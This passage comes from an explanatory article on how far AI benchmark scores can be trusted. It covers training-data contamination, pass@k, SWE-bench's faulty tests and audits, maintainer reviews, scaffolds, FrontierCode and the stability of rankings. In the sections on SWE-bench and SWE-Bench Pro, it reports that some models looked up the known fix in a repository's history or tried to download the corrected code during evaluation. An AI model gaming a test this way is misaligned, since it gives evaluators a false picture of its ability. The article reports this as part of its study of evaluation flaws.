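| Java to C# translation (CodeTrans), BLEU | 87.56 | 87.41 | 70.02 | 58.77 |
| Java summarisation, BLEU | 18.80 | 17.55 | 14.10 | 13.15 |
| Python summarisation, BLEU | 19.23 | 19.06 | 17.21 | 16.02 |
| Python code search, mean reciprocal rank | 79.04 | 78.31 | 75.07 | 73.86 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, which CodeXGLUE's baselines use, exposure added at most 1.25 points on the overlapping items, and two of the four differences could be due to chance. Across all of CodeTrans, the gain would be about 0.03 points with ordinary fine-tuning and about 2.5 with prefix tuning. Fine-tuning probably overwrites some of what a model has memorised, so the small effects in older models may not carry over to models that users only prompt.

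The experiment has limits. The models made 20 passes over their small training sets, which encourages memorisation. There was only one pretraining run of each kind, and the model pretrained on the CodeTrans functions may have learned general features of those projects as well as memorising particular items.

For NLI, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested whether exposure explains why models can still answer many MNLI items with all the nouns removed or the words shuffled. It compared items whose premises occur in OLMo's data with items whose premises do not, using four models, four test sets and five ways of altering the text. Only seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and not all in the same direction. The study then collected 368 new items based on text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. When the nouns were removed, all eight models tested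 coped better on new items in MNLI's style than on new items that lacked MNLI's usual clues, so shortcuts explain the pattern better than memory. These results do not show whether exposure raises scores on unaltered items, and seeing a premise is a mild form of exposure.

Another way to measure the gain is to write a new version of a test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school mathematics problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Training on very similar exercises could also cause a drop, even if a model never saw the original questions. The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee.

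Organisers can also compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training data end. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) cites an early example from March 2023, a remark that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems on the contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Such a gap cannot be due to chance, though it could reflect a change in the problems. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT did up to five times worse on LeetCode problems published after January 2022.

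LiveCodeBench, from 2024, regularly collects new contest problems and records their dates, so that models can be tested on problems published after their training data end. In its tests, one DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards, while most other models' scores stayed fairly steady. If the newer problems had simply been harder, all the models should have done worse. Zhou and colleagues found none of LiveCodeBench's 1,432 items in StarCoder's data, which end in 2022. A newer model's training data may include the same problems, so testers have to choose the dates separately for each model.

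## Grading code by running tests

BLEU and CodeBLEU compare generated code with a reference, so they can reward broken code and penalise correct code written another way. A grading program avoids this problem by running the code on some inputs and comparing its outputs with the right ones, however the code is written. This measures **functional correctness**, whether code does what someone asked for. The result depends on the quality of the tests, which can accept wrong code and reject code that works.

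### HumanEval and pass@k

OpenAI did much to establish this method with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A model receives a function's name, inputs and description and writes the body, and the grader runs about eight tests per problem. The team wrote the problems by hand because its model, Codex, had trained on public code that contained answers to many existing exercises. For four of the problems, the team also compared the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect programs, and the scores overlapped too much to separate the two groups cleanly.

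A language model can write a different program on each attempt. HumanEval therefore reports **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. Suppose a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n programs, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The probability that a random choice includes at least one success is

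pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible choices, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures:

pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 = 0.917

The benchmark's score is the average over all problems. A simpler calculation uses the success rate of 3/10 to get 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. This estimate is too low on average because it allows the same failed program to be drawn more than once.

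A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which program works. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one program per problem, and 77.5% when only one of 100 programs had to pass. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the program to which the model assigned the highest probability, the figure was 44.5%. Most of the benefit of 100 attempts therefore depended on having tests to identify a working program.

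### What extra tests did to HumanEval scores

HumanEval's tests, about eight per problem, miss many mistakes in code. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues used a tool called EvalPlus to increase the number of tests about 80-fold. They had ChatGPT write some difficult inputs, altered these automatically to produce many more, and ran a checked reference solution to get the correct outputs.

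In one problem, a program must return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements and then converted them to a set, which in Python has no guaranteed order. The numbers happened to come out sorted in the original tests, so the program passed, but they came out unsorted in some of the new tests.

| Model | HumanEval, pass@1 | With the extra tests |
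|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

The weak tests had inflated some models' scores more than others', so Phind-CodeLlama, a model with public weights, overtook ChatGPT on the stricter tests. The EvalPlus team also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions.

### How SWE-bench works

HumanEval's functions stand alone, whereas most programming means changing software that already exists. SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the website GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a user's report of a fault or request for a feature, and from the pull request (a proposed set of changes) with which a developer resolved it. A task runs as follows:

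1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's repository, meaning all its files, as they stood before the fix.
2. It explores the files and produces a **patch**, a set of edits.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. The model never sees these tests.
4. The grader also runs regression tests, which passed both before and after the fix, to check that the patch has not broken anything else.
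5. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

The project's developers wrote most of these tests to confirm that their own fix worked. They had no reason to make the tests accept every other possible fix, and this caused much of the later trouble.

OpenAI tried to remove the worst cases in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each task for a clear description and fair tests. OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

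The selection also narrowed what the benchmark covers. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. The reviewers judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Brand and Denain read 40 of the tasks that all five of the best systems had failed and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5–10% of the whole set is invalid.

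### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

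| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue. A correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error before the tests run.

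One example of a wide test comes from sympy, a mathematics library. A developer fixed three faults in the function `nthroot_mod` with one pull request, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

### Remembered fixes

OpenAI also suspected that models had seen the answers, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly dated its introduction to about Django 4.1. The model could have learned this later history from release notes without ever seeing the benchmark.

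To look for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the reference fix, so another model checked that it had not given too much away. Each of the three models reproduced details of at least one task, but the published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and returned the corrected pattern for valid usernames, with the right line numbers.
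- GPT-5.2 received a hint about a missing username and recalled that the fix also checks for a missing password. OpenAI calls its answer exact, although it put the new lines too early in the function.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix deleted. Those lines were in the public repository before the fix, so the model could have learned them without seeing the answer.

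OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so the examples show that contamination occurred but not how much it raised any score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Measuring unstated requirements

OpenAI's engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models compare the issue with its tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models flagged a task if they judged that a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. Among tasks that human reviewers had already assessed, they flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmark, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

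In one flagged task, a Django date field crashes when someone enters a very large year. The tests pass only if the field returns the text "0-0-0". Returning the date as entered would also stop the crash, and Django already does this for other invalid dates.

Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the flagged tests, and used the loosened tests to regrade 2,186 patches from the 30 best public submissions that had failed the originals. Of these, 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so for comparison they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29% of the failed patches now passed, most of them on five tasks. In four of those five tasks, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a related case.

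The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests reject some working code. The 61% is an upper limit, since a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the regrading does not fully check the judges' verdicts.

### How a model could score 97%

OpenAI described the 82 faulty tasks, 16.4% of Verified, as "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human". If all of them were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But as of September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, with 97.0%. It failed only 15 tasks, so it solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had called faulty. Six other models scored 95% or more, and Vals AI has since retired the test as saturated.

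Part of the answer is that a faulty test doesn't necessarily block every solution. A narrow test rejects some correct fixes but accepts those that make the same choices as the original developer. The 30 public submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others, so the faults were a serious obstacle but not a complete one. Claude Opus 5 must have solved at least 102 of the 117 flagged tasks, or 87%, and something besides the looseness of the tests must explain the rise from 31%.

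One possible explanation is that models have become better at guessing what the tests expect. The tests often expect the conventional choice, and a model that reads the surrounding code closely will make that choice more often. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks in the set classed as sound for requirements such as a fixed order or an exact error message, yet nearly all the leading submissions had passed them. Vals AI's results by difficulty are also consistent with growing ability. With the same tools, GPT-5.5 solved half of the 42 tasks rated as taking one to four hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98% of them.

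Memorisation could produce the same pattern, since a long fix contains more unstated details to recall. It is the more plausible explanation of how models meet a requirement such as `edit_only`, which is hard to infer from the issue. But half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so older models could have memorised them too. Memorisation explains the recent rise only if newer models were trained on more of this material or retained it better.

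A model may also look the answer up during the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes models that searched a repository's stored history for the later fix or tried to download the corrected code. CAIS and Epoch AI hide that history. Vals AI describes isolated test environments but does not mention removing later changes, so its published method does not rule out a model finding the fix in the history.

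Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes. Aggarwal and Hu suggest prompting models to supply the unstated details from the issue alone, then again with the repository, and comparing models released at different times. A detail that a model supplies without the repository probably comes from memory or a lucky guess, while one it supplies only with the repository is more likely to be inferred.

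### SWE-Bench Pro and a retracted recommendation

SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The tasks are longer than those in Verified, and the models receive fuller instructions. The best score on the public tasks still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

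An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the repositories investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so any faults the filter missed would raise the figure.

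The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Such tests inflate scores because an incomplete fix can pass, whereas strict tests and vague instructions lower scores. These errors can partly cancel out in the total score, but the results for individual tasks would still be wrong.

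The best model scored 80.3%, which means it failed about 144 tasks. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones, though some of those may only have had weak tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

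Other audits report different rates, depending on how they define a fault. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the tasks, but without a set of Pro tasks known to be sound, they could not measure false alarms. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that classified 15–24% of tasks as unsolvable. A repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), fixes some tasks and discards others, leaving 642.

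### What maintainers would accept

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most projects apply to new code. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, may refuse a patch that works but is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers from three projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know which patches came from people and which from AI.

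Maintainers do not always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models' scores with maintainers were 34.9 points below their test scores, or 24.2 points below after the adjustment. These gaps imply averages of about 58% on the tests and 23% with maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment. Some rejected patches had only stylistic faults, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem, so the tests had missed functional errors. In SWE-ABS, a separate study that Aggarwal and Hu cite, stronger tests rejected about 20% of the leading submissions' patches that Verified's own tests had accepted.

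The size of METR's gap is less certain than its direction. The 68% rate comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of about 6.8 points, which METR's margins of error don't include. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true rate were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after comments. The reviewers worked without their usual automatic checks, and the issues were old enough that they may have recognised the human fixes. In the models' favour, METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which a real project might have required. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write code that maintainers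 prefer.

### Why METR and OpenAI seem to disagree

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches on 27 issues and found a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected for only one issue, or 3.7%. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited. Several differences between the samples account for much of the gap between these percentages.

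OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to be the cause. METR took its patches from a pilot and a later check rather than at random, and some of the models it studied were weaker than o3. A weak model fails mostly because its code is wrong. If a model fails 250 of Verified's 500 tasks, the 82 faulty ones can explain at most a third of its failures, but if it fails only 100, they could explain up to 82%. Tests that are fairly accurate for one generation of models can therefore be misleading for the next.

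The reviewers in the two studies also judged different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for any correct solution that the tests would reject, while METR's maintainers decided whether to accept one particular patch. A task can have a faulty test and still receive a bad patch, and a maintainer might reject a working patch because of its style. The choice of projects probably matters less, since Aggarwal and Hu's flag rate ranged only from 20% to 31% across the seven projects with at least 20 tasks.

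With 27 issues, the 95% interval around METR's 3.7% runs from about 1% to 18%. That is too imprecise to show that wrongly rejected patches are rare, and if they are common, METR's 24-point figure overestimates the gap. Among patches that passed the tests, maintainers accepted fewer of those written by AI than of those written by people, and this result does not depend on wrongly rejected patches being rare.

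### The software around the model

A SWE-bench score measures a model and its **scaffold** together. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control program that let the model read files, run commands and try again. It also sets how long the model may work.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI replaced its scaffold for Verified, updated the test environments and changed the limits on how much text a model may process. It retested the main models, which had not changed, and reported that performance improved "significantly", without giving a figure. Epoch AI now shows only results from the new version by default, since a graph combining old and new scores would show progress that came from the set-up. Because the three changes were made together, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

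In earlier examples from Brand and Denain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on Verified with a standard scaffold and 70.2% with a custom one. They measured 33% for one DeepSeek model with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another scaffold.

A scaffold can also change which model scores higher. CAIS tested three OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro with Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and with Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent.

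| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |

The largest model leads the smallest by 13 points with Terminus-2 but by under 3 points with Codex, where nano moves ahead of mini. A developer's own scaffold does not always raise scores. On Vals AI's table for Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with a simple command-line scaffold and 76.4% with Codex.

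Using one plain scaffold for every model, as Vals AI does for most of its results, makes the comparison more even. It may still favour models that are good at command-line work, and it does not show what a customer would get from a company's product. A buyer comparing products would want each model tested in its own scaffold, with the scaffold's name beside the score.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

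Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark as a test of whether a maintainer would merge a change into the project. Graders use hidden tests together with criteria that maintainers wrote for each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these cover correct behaviour, regressions, clean style and the project's conventions.

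The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), followed in October. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
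|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The new version separates these models much better, with scores spanning 28 points instead of 11. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%. At least that share of its patches clear every blocking criterion, because a patch that clears them all can still lose points on the other criteria. The score is therefore not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge.

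FrontierCode 2.0 deliberately checks for things that the instructions leave out. If the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a model has to find and fix both. OpenAI objected to hidden requirements of this general kind in SWE-bench. The difference is whether a careful developer could work out the requirement from the project. They could work out that the bug needs fixing in both places, but they would have to guess the name `get_annotation`.

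In many less clear cases, the result depends on the judgement of the maintainer who wrote the criteria. Cognition audits the criteria and corrects the original developers' fixes where it finds faults. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. But METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so two maintainers could easily set different criteria for the same task. Having a second maintainer grade a sample of the patches would show how much the scores depend on one person's standards.

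## Whether scores and rankings hold on other tests

All eight models in Cognition's comparison scored lower on FrontierCode 2.0 than on version 1.1, but the same two models led both tables. A benchmark result can be used to predict that a model will score about as well on other tests, or that a group of models will rank in about the same order. The second claim has much better evidence, though mostly from older models.

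The table gives invented accuracy scores for four models on an established test and two new ones.

| Model | Established test | New test 1 | New test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 81 | 84 |
| B | 88 | 76 | 91 |
| C | 85 | 72 | 80 |
| D | 79 | 63 | 89 |
| Average | 86 | 73 | 86 |

On new test 1, every model scores at least 11 points lower, but the order stays the same. Model A falls well short of its original 92%, though the original ranking would still have been enough to pick the best of the four models. On new test 2, the average score is unchanged, but the original ranking doesn't help predict the new one.

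Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Four models make six pairs. New test 1 keeps all six in the same order, so τ is 1. New test 2 keeps three and reverses three, so τ is 0. The two versions of FrontierCode rank 24 of 28 pairs in the same order and reverse the other four, so τ is (24 − 4)/28, or about 0.71.

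### New test sets for old benchmarks

The best-known check of both claims comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes of tiny images. They repeated the original steps as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions, and sampled 10,000 images. The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

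| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A, large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order hardly changed. The movement at the top of the ImageNet table involves models that were 0.4 points apart to begin with. A straight line describes the relation between the two sets of scores well:

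new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope of 1.11 means that each point gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of about 1.11 points on the new one. If teams had raised their original scores by fitting their models to that test's images, the later models' gains should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely cause of the drop, although they cannot rule out a form of it that lowers every model's score on the new test by the same amount.

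"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that small differences in how people selected the images may explain why models scored lower on its new test set. It compares three versions of that set, all drawn from the same pool of photographs and with checked labels. In the first, an average of 73% of workers had picked each image as an example of its class, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original ImageNet test set. In the second, the average was 85%, and models scored 3.2 points lower. In the third, it was 93%, and they scored 2.1 points higher. An easily overlooked choice therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points. It does not fully explain the original drop, however, because workers had picked the original images slightly less often (71%) than those in the first version.

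Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order survives. Each AI model has a skill s, and the items in a test have an average difficulty μ with a spread of σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, models with skills of 2 and 1 score 92% and 76%. If average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 86% and 64%. Both fall, the weaker one by more, and the order stays the same because it depends only on s. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than the true explanation. It also assumes that one number describes a model's skill on every item. If models have different strengths, as in new test 2 above, the order can change.

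Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran a comparable study on language in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They built four new test sets for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the source of GLUE's QNLI task. On new passages from Wikipedia, the original source, they found no evidence of adaptive overfitting after years of heavy use. The models' average F1 score fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores fell little or not at all, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the models' losses. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, count both replications among the studies in which rankings carried over far better than scores.

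### Hardt's case for rankings

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt concludes from such results that rankings, rather than scores, are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He accepts the usual complaints, including that models exploit quirks of the data and that scores mislead when people compare them with human performance. Researchers can still use a test with those faults to decide which of two methods to develop further.

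Hardt's most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy material from the web and made as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is strong evidence about designs but weaker evidence about finished models, because every design in the experiment had the same training data. Language models are trained on different and often secret data, and Hardt says the stable rankings of the ImageNet years do not extend to suites of many tasks for language models.

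### Where rankings disagree

Zhang and colleagues measured the disagreement by prompting 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, including seven of GLUE's nine tasks. The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing benchmarks on the same subject helped little, since the τ between the two mathematics benchmarks was only 0.55.

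Two tests of the same task can rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, two benchmarks on which models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and name the group behind an attack. The rank correlation (τ) between the benchmarks' orderings of the same ten models was only 0.29 for rating severity and 0.24 for naming the group. The benchmarks use different rules for extracting answers, accepting alternative names and scoring. Yet a single component accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across the study's tasks. Both results can hold because tests may produce the same broad split between strong and weak models but order models of similar ability differently.

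*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compared 13 models on tests of harmful output, also found that the least stable models sat in the middle of the ranking. One of them, a model specialised for finance, ranged over nine places depending on the test and scoring method. Buyers usually choose between similar models, so they often need to rely on the unstable part of a ranking.

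The wide range of models also makes the ImageNet result less impressive. Accuracy on the original test ran from 21% to 83%, and models that different easily stay in the same order on a new test. But ResNet-152, Inception v3 and DenseNet-161 were within 1.2 points of each other and moved by at most one place, so the wide range cannot be the only reason the ranking held.

### Giving every model the same practice

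Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed one cause of the disagreement and a remedy. Some models have practised a kind of task more than others before anyone tests them. This differs from contamination, since a model can practise multiple-choice science questions without ever seeing the ones in the test. An otherwise weaker model may then come out ahead because it was better prepared. Their remedy, which Zhang and colleagues call train-before-test, works as follows:

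1. The testers take the benchmark's training set, up to 50,000 examples in Zhang and colleagues' study.
2. They fine-tune every model on it for five passes, try three learning rates and keep the version that does best on separate validation data.
3. They score all the fine-tuned models on the test set and rank them.

GLUE's entrants also fine-tuned their models, but here one group of testers applies the same procedure to every model.

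| | Prompted directly | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions Open with the other benchmarks, τ | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Between language understanding benchmarks, τ | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks with rankings by text prediction, τ | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Variation explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |

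Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. A τ of 0.76 means that two benchmarks rank about 88% of model pairs in the same order. The first component is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The last row therefore suggests that one underlying quality accounts for most of the variation that remains after practice.

Fine-tuning could in principle create this agreement instead of revealing it. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted text published in 2025, which none of them could have trained on. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the agreement between this ranking and the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning was 0.78, so the order was largely present before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was only 0.51.

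Two features of the study make the agreement look somewhat better than it might elsewhere. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and size alone is enough to rank many of them. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because fine-tuning produced anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Their figures apply to benchmarks where fine-tuning works, and to models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

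The method costs more than prompting, many newer benchmarks have no training set, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. It measures what a model could do after adaptation, which matters to a team choosing a model to train further, but Zhang and colleagues agree that someone who will use a model as it comes needs the direct score.

Equal practice might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper, treats a leaderboard as a game between developers who decide how much to train for the test. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. If the organisers tune every model before testing it, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality. Whether real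 companies would behave this way is untested.

### Practice without a training set

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replace the training set with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The procedure has two stages:

1. The model practises on one example with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
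2. It answers the test questions many times. For each question, the most common answer counts as correct, and the model earns a reward for agreeing with it.

The second stage trains models on the test questions without using the official answers. To check whether this inflates scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

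In Wang and Heckel's plots, the rankings on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA disagree under direct testing but become much more alike after the procedure. The procedure also avoids fine-tuning's heavy dependence on the choice of training data for reasoning tasks. One model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points with the fine-tuning dataset, compared with less than one point when Wang and Heckel changed the single example.

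Wang and Heckel then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had trained further for reasoning. Under direct testing, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points, but after the method was applied, the lead nearly vanished. They infer that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But the method is itself a form of reasoning training, so it may instead give the base model the same real improvement that the other versions had already received. One group of models, trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead.

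### The objection to "general" ability

Even a perfectly stable ranking does not establish what ability it measures. Raji and colleagues raise this problem with the word "general" in GLUE's name. They accept that success on the suite shows that a model can do well across its tasks, but deny that this amounts to general language understanding. The tasks leave out pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, and do not properly test negation, although GLUE's unscored diagnostic set includes negation.

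"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" also objects that GLUE mixes two kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of English grammar is fairly self-contained and carries over from one text to another, while knowledge of the world has no limit, so no fixed set of questions can sample it fully. The paper argues that adding more tasks would not fix this, and compares such suites to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the world. It recommends using benchmarks only for specific, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities by other means, such as systematic sets of test cases and analysis of a model's errors.

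When DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on why an average over unrelated tasks is hard to interpret. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for a botanist classifying irises, but anyone planning to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%.

In 2021, Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, and George Dahl made validity a criterion for language benchmarks. Raji and colleagues quote them as saying they "know of no simple test" for whether a benchmark meets it. An organiser can count test items or wrong labels, but no similar count shows whether the items measure the intended ability.

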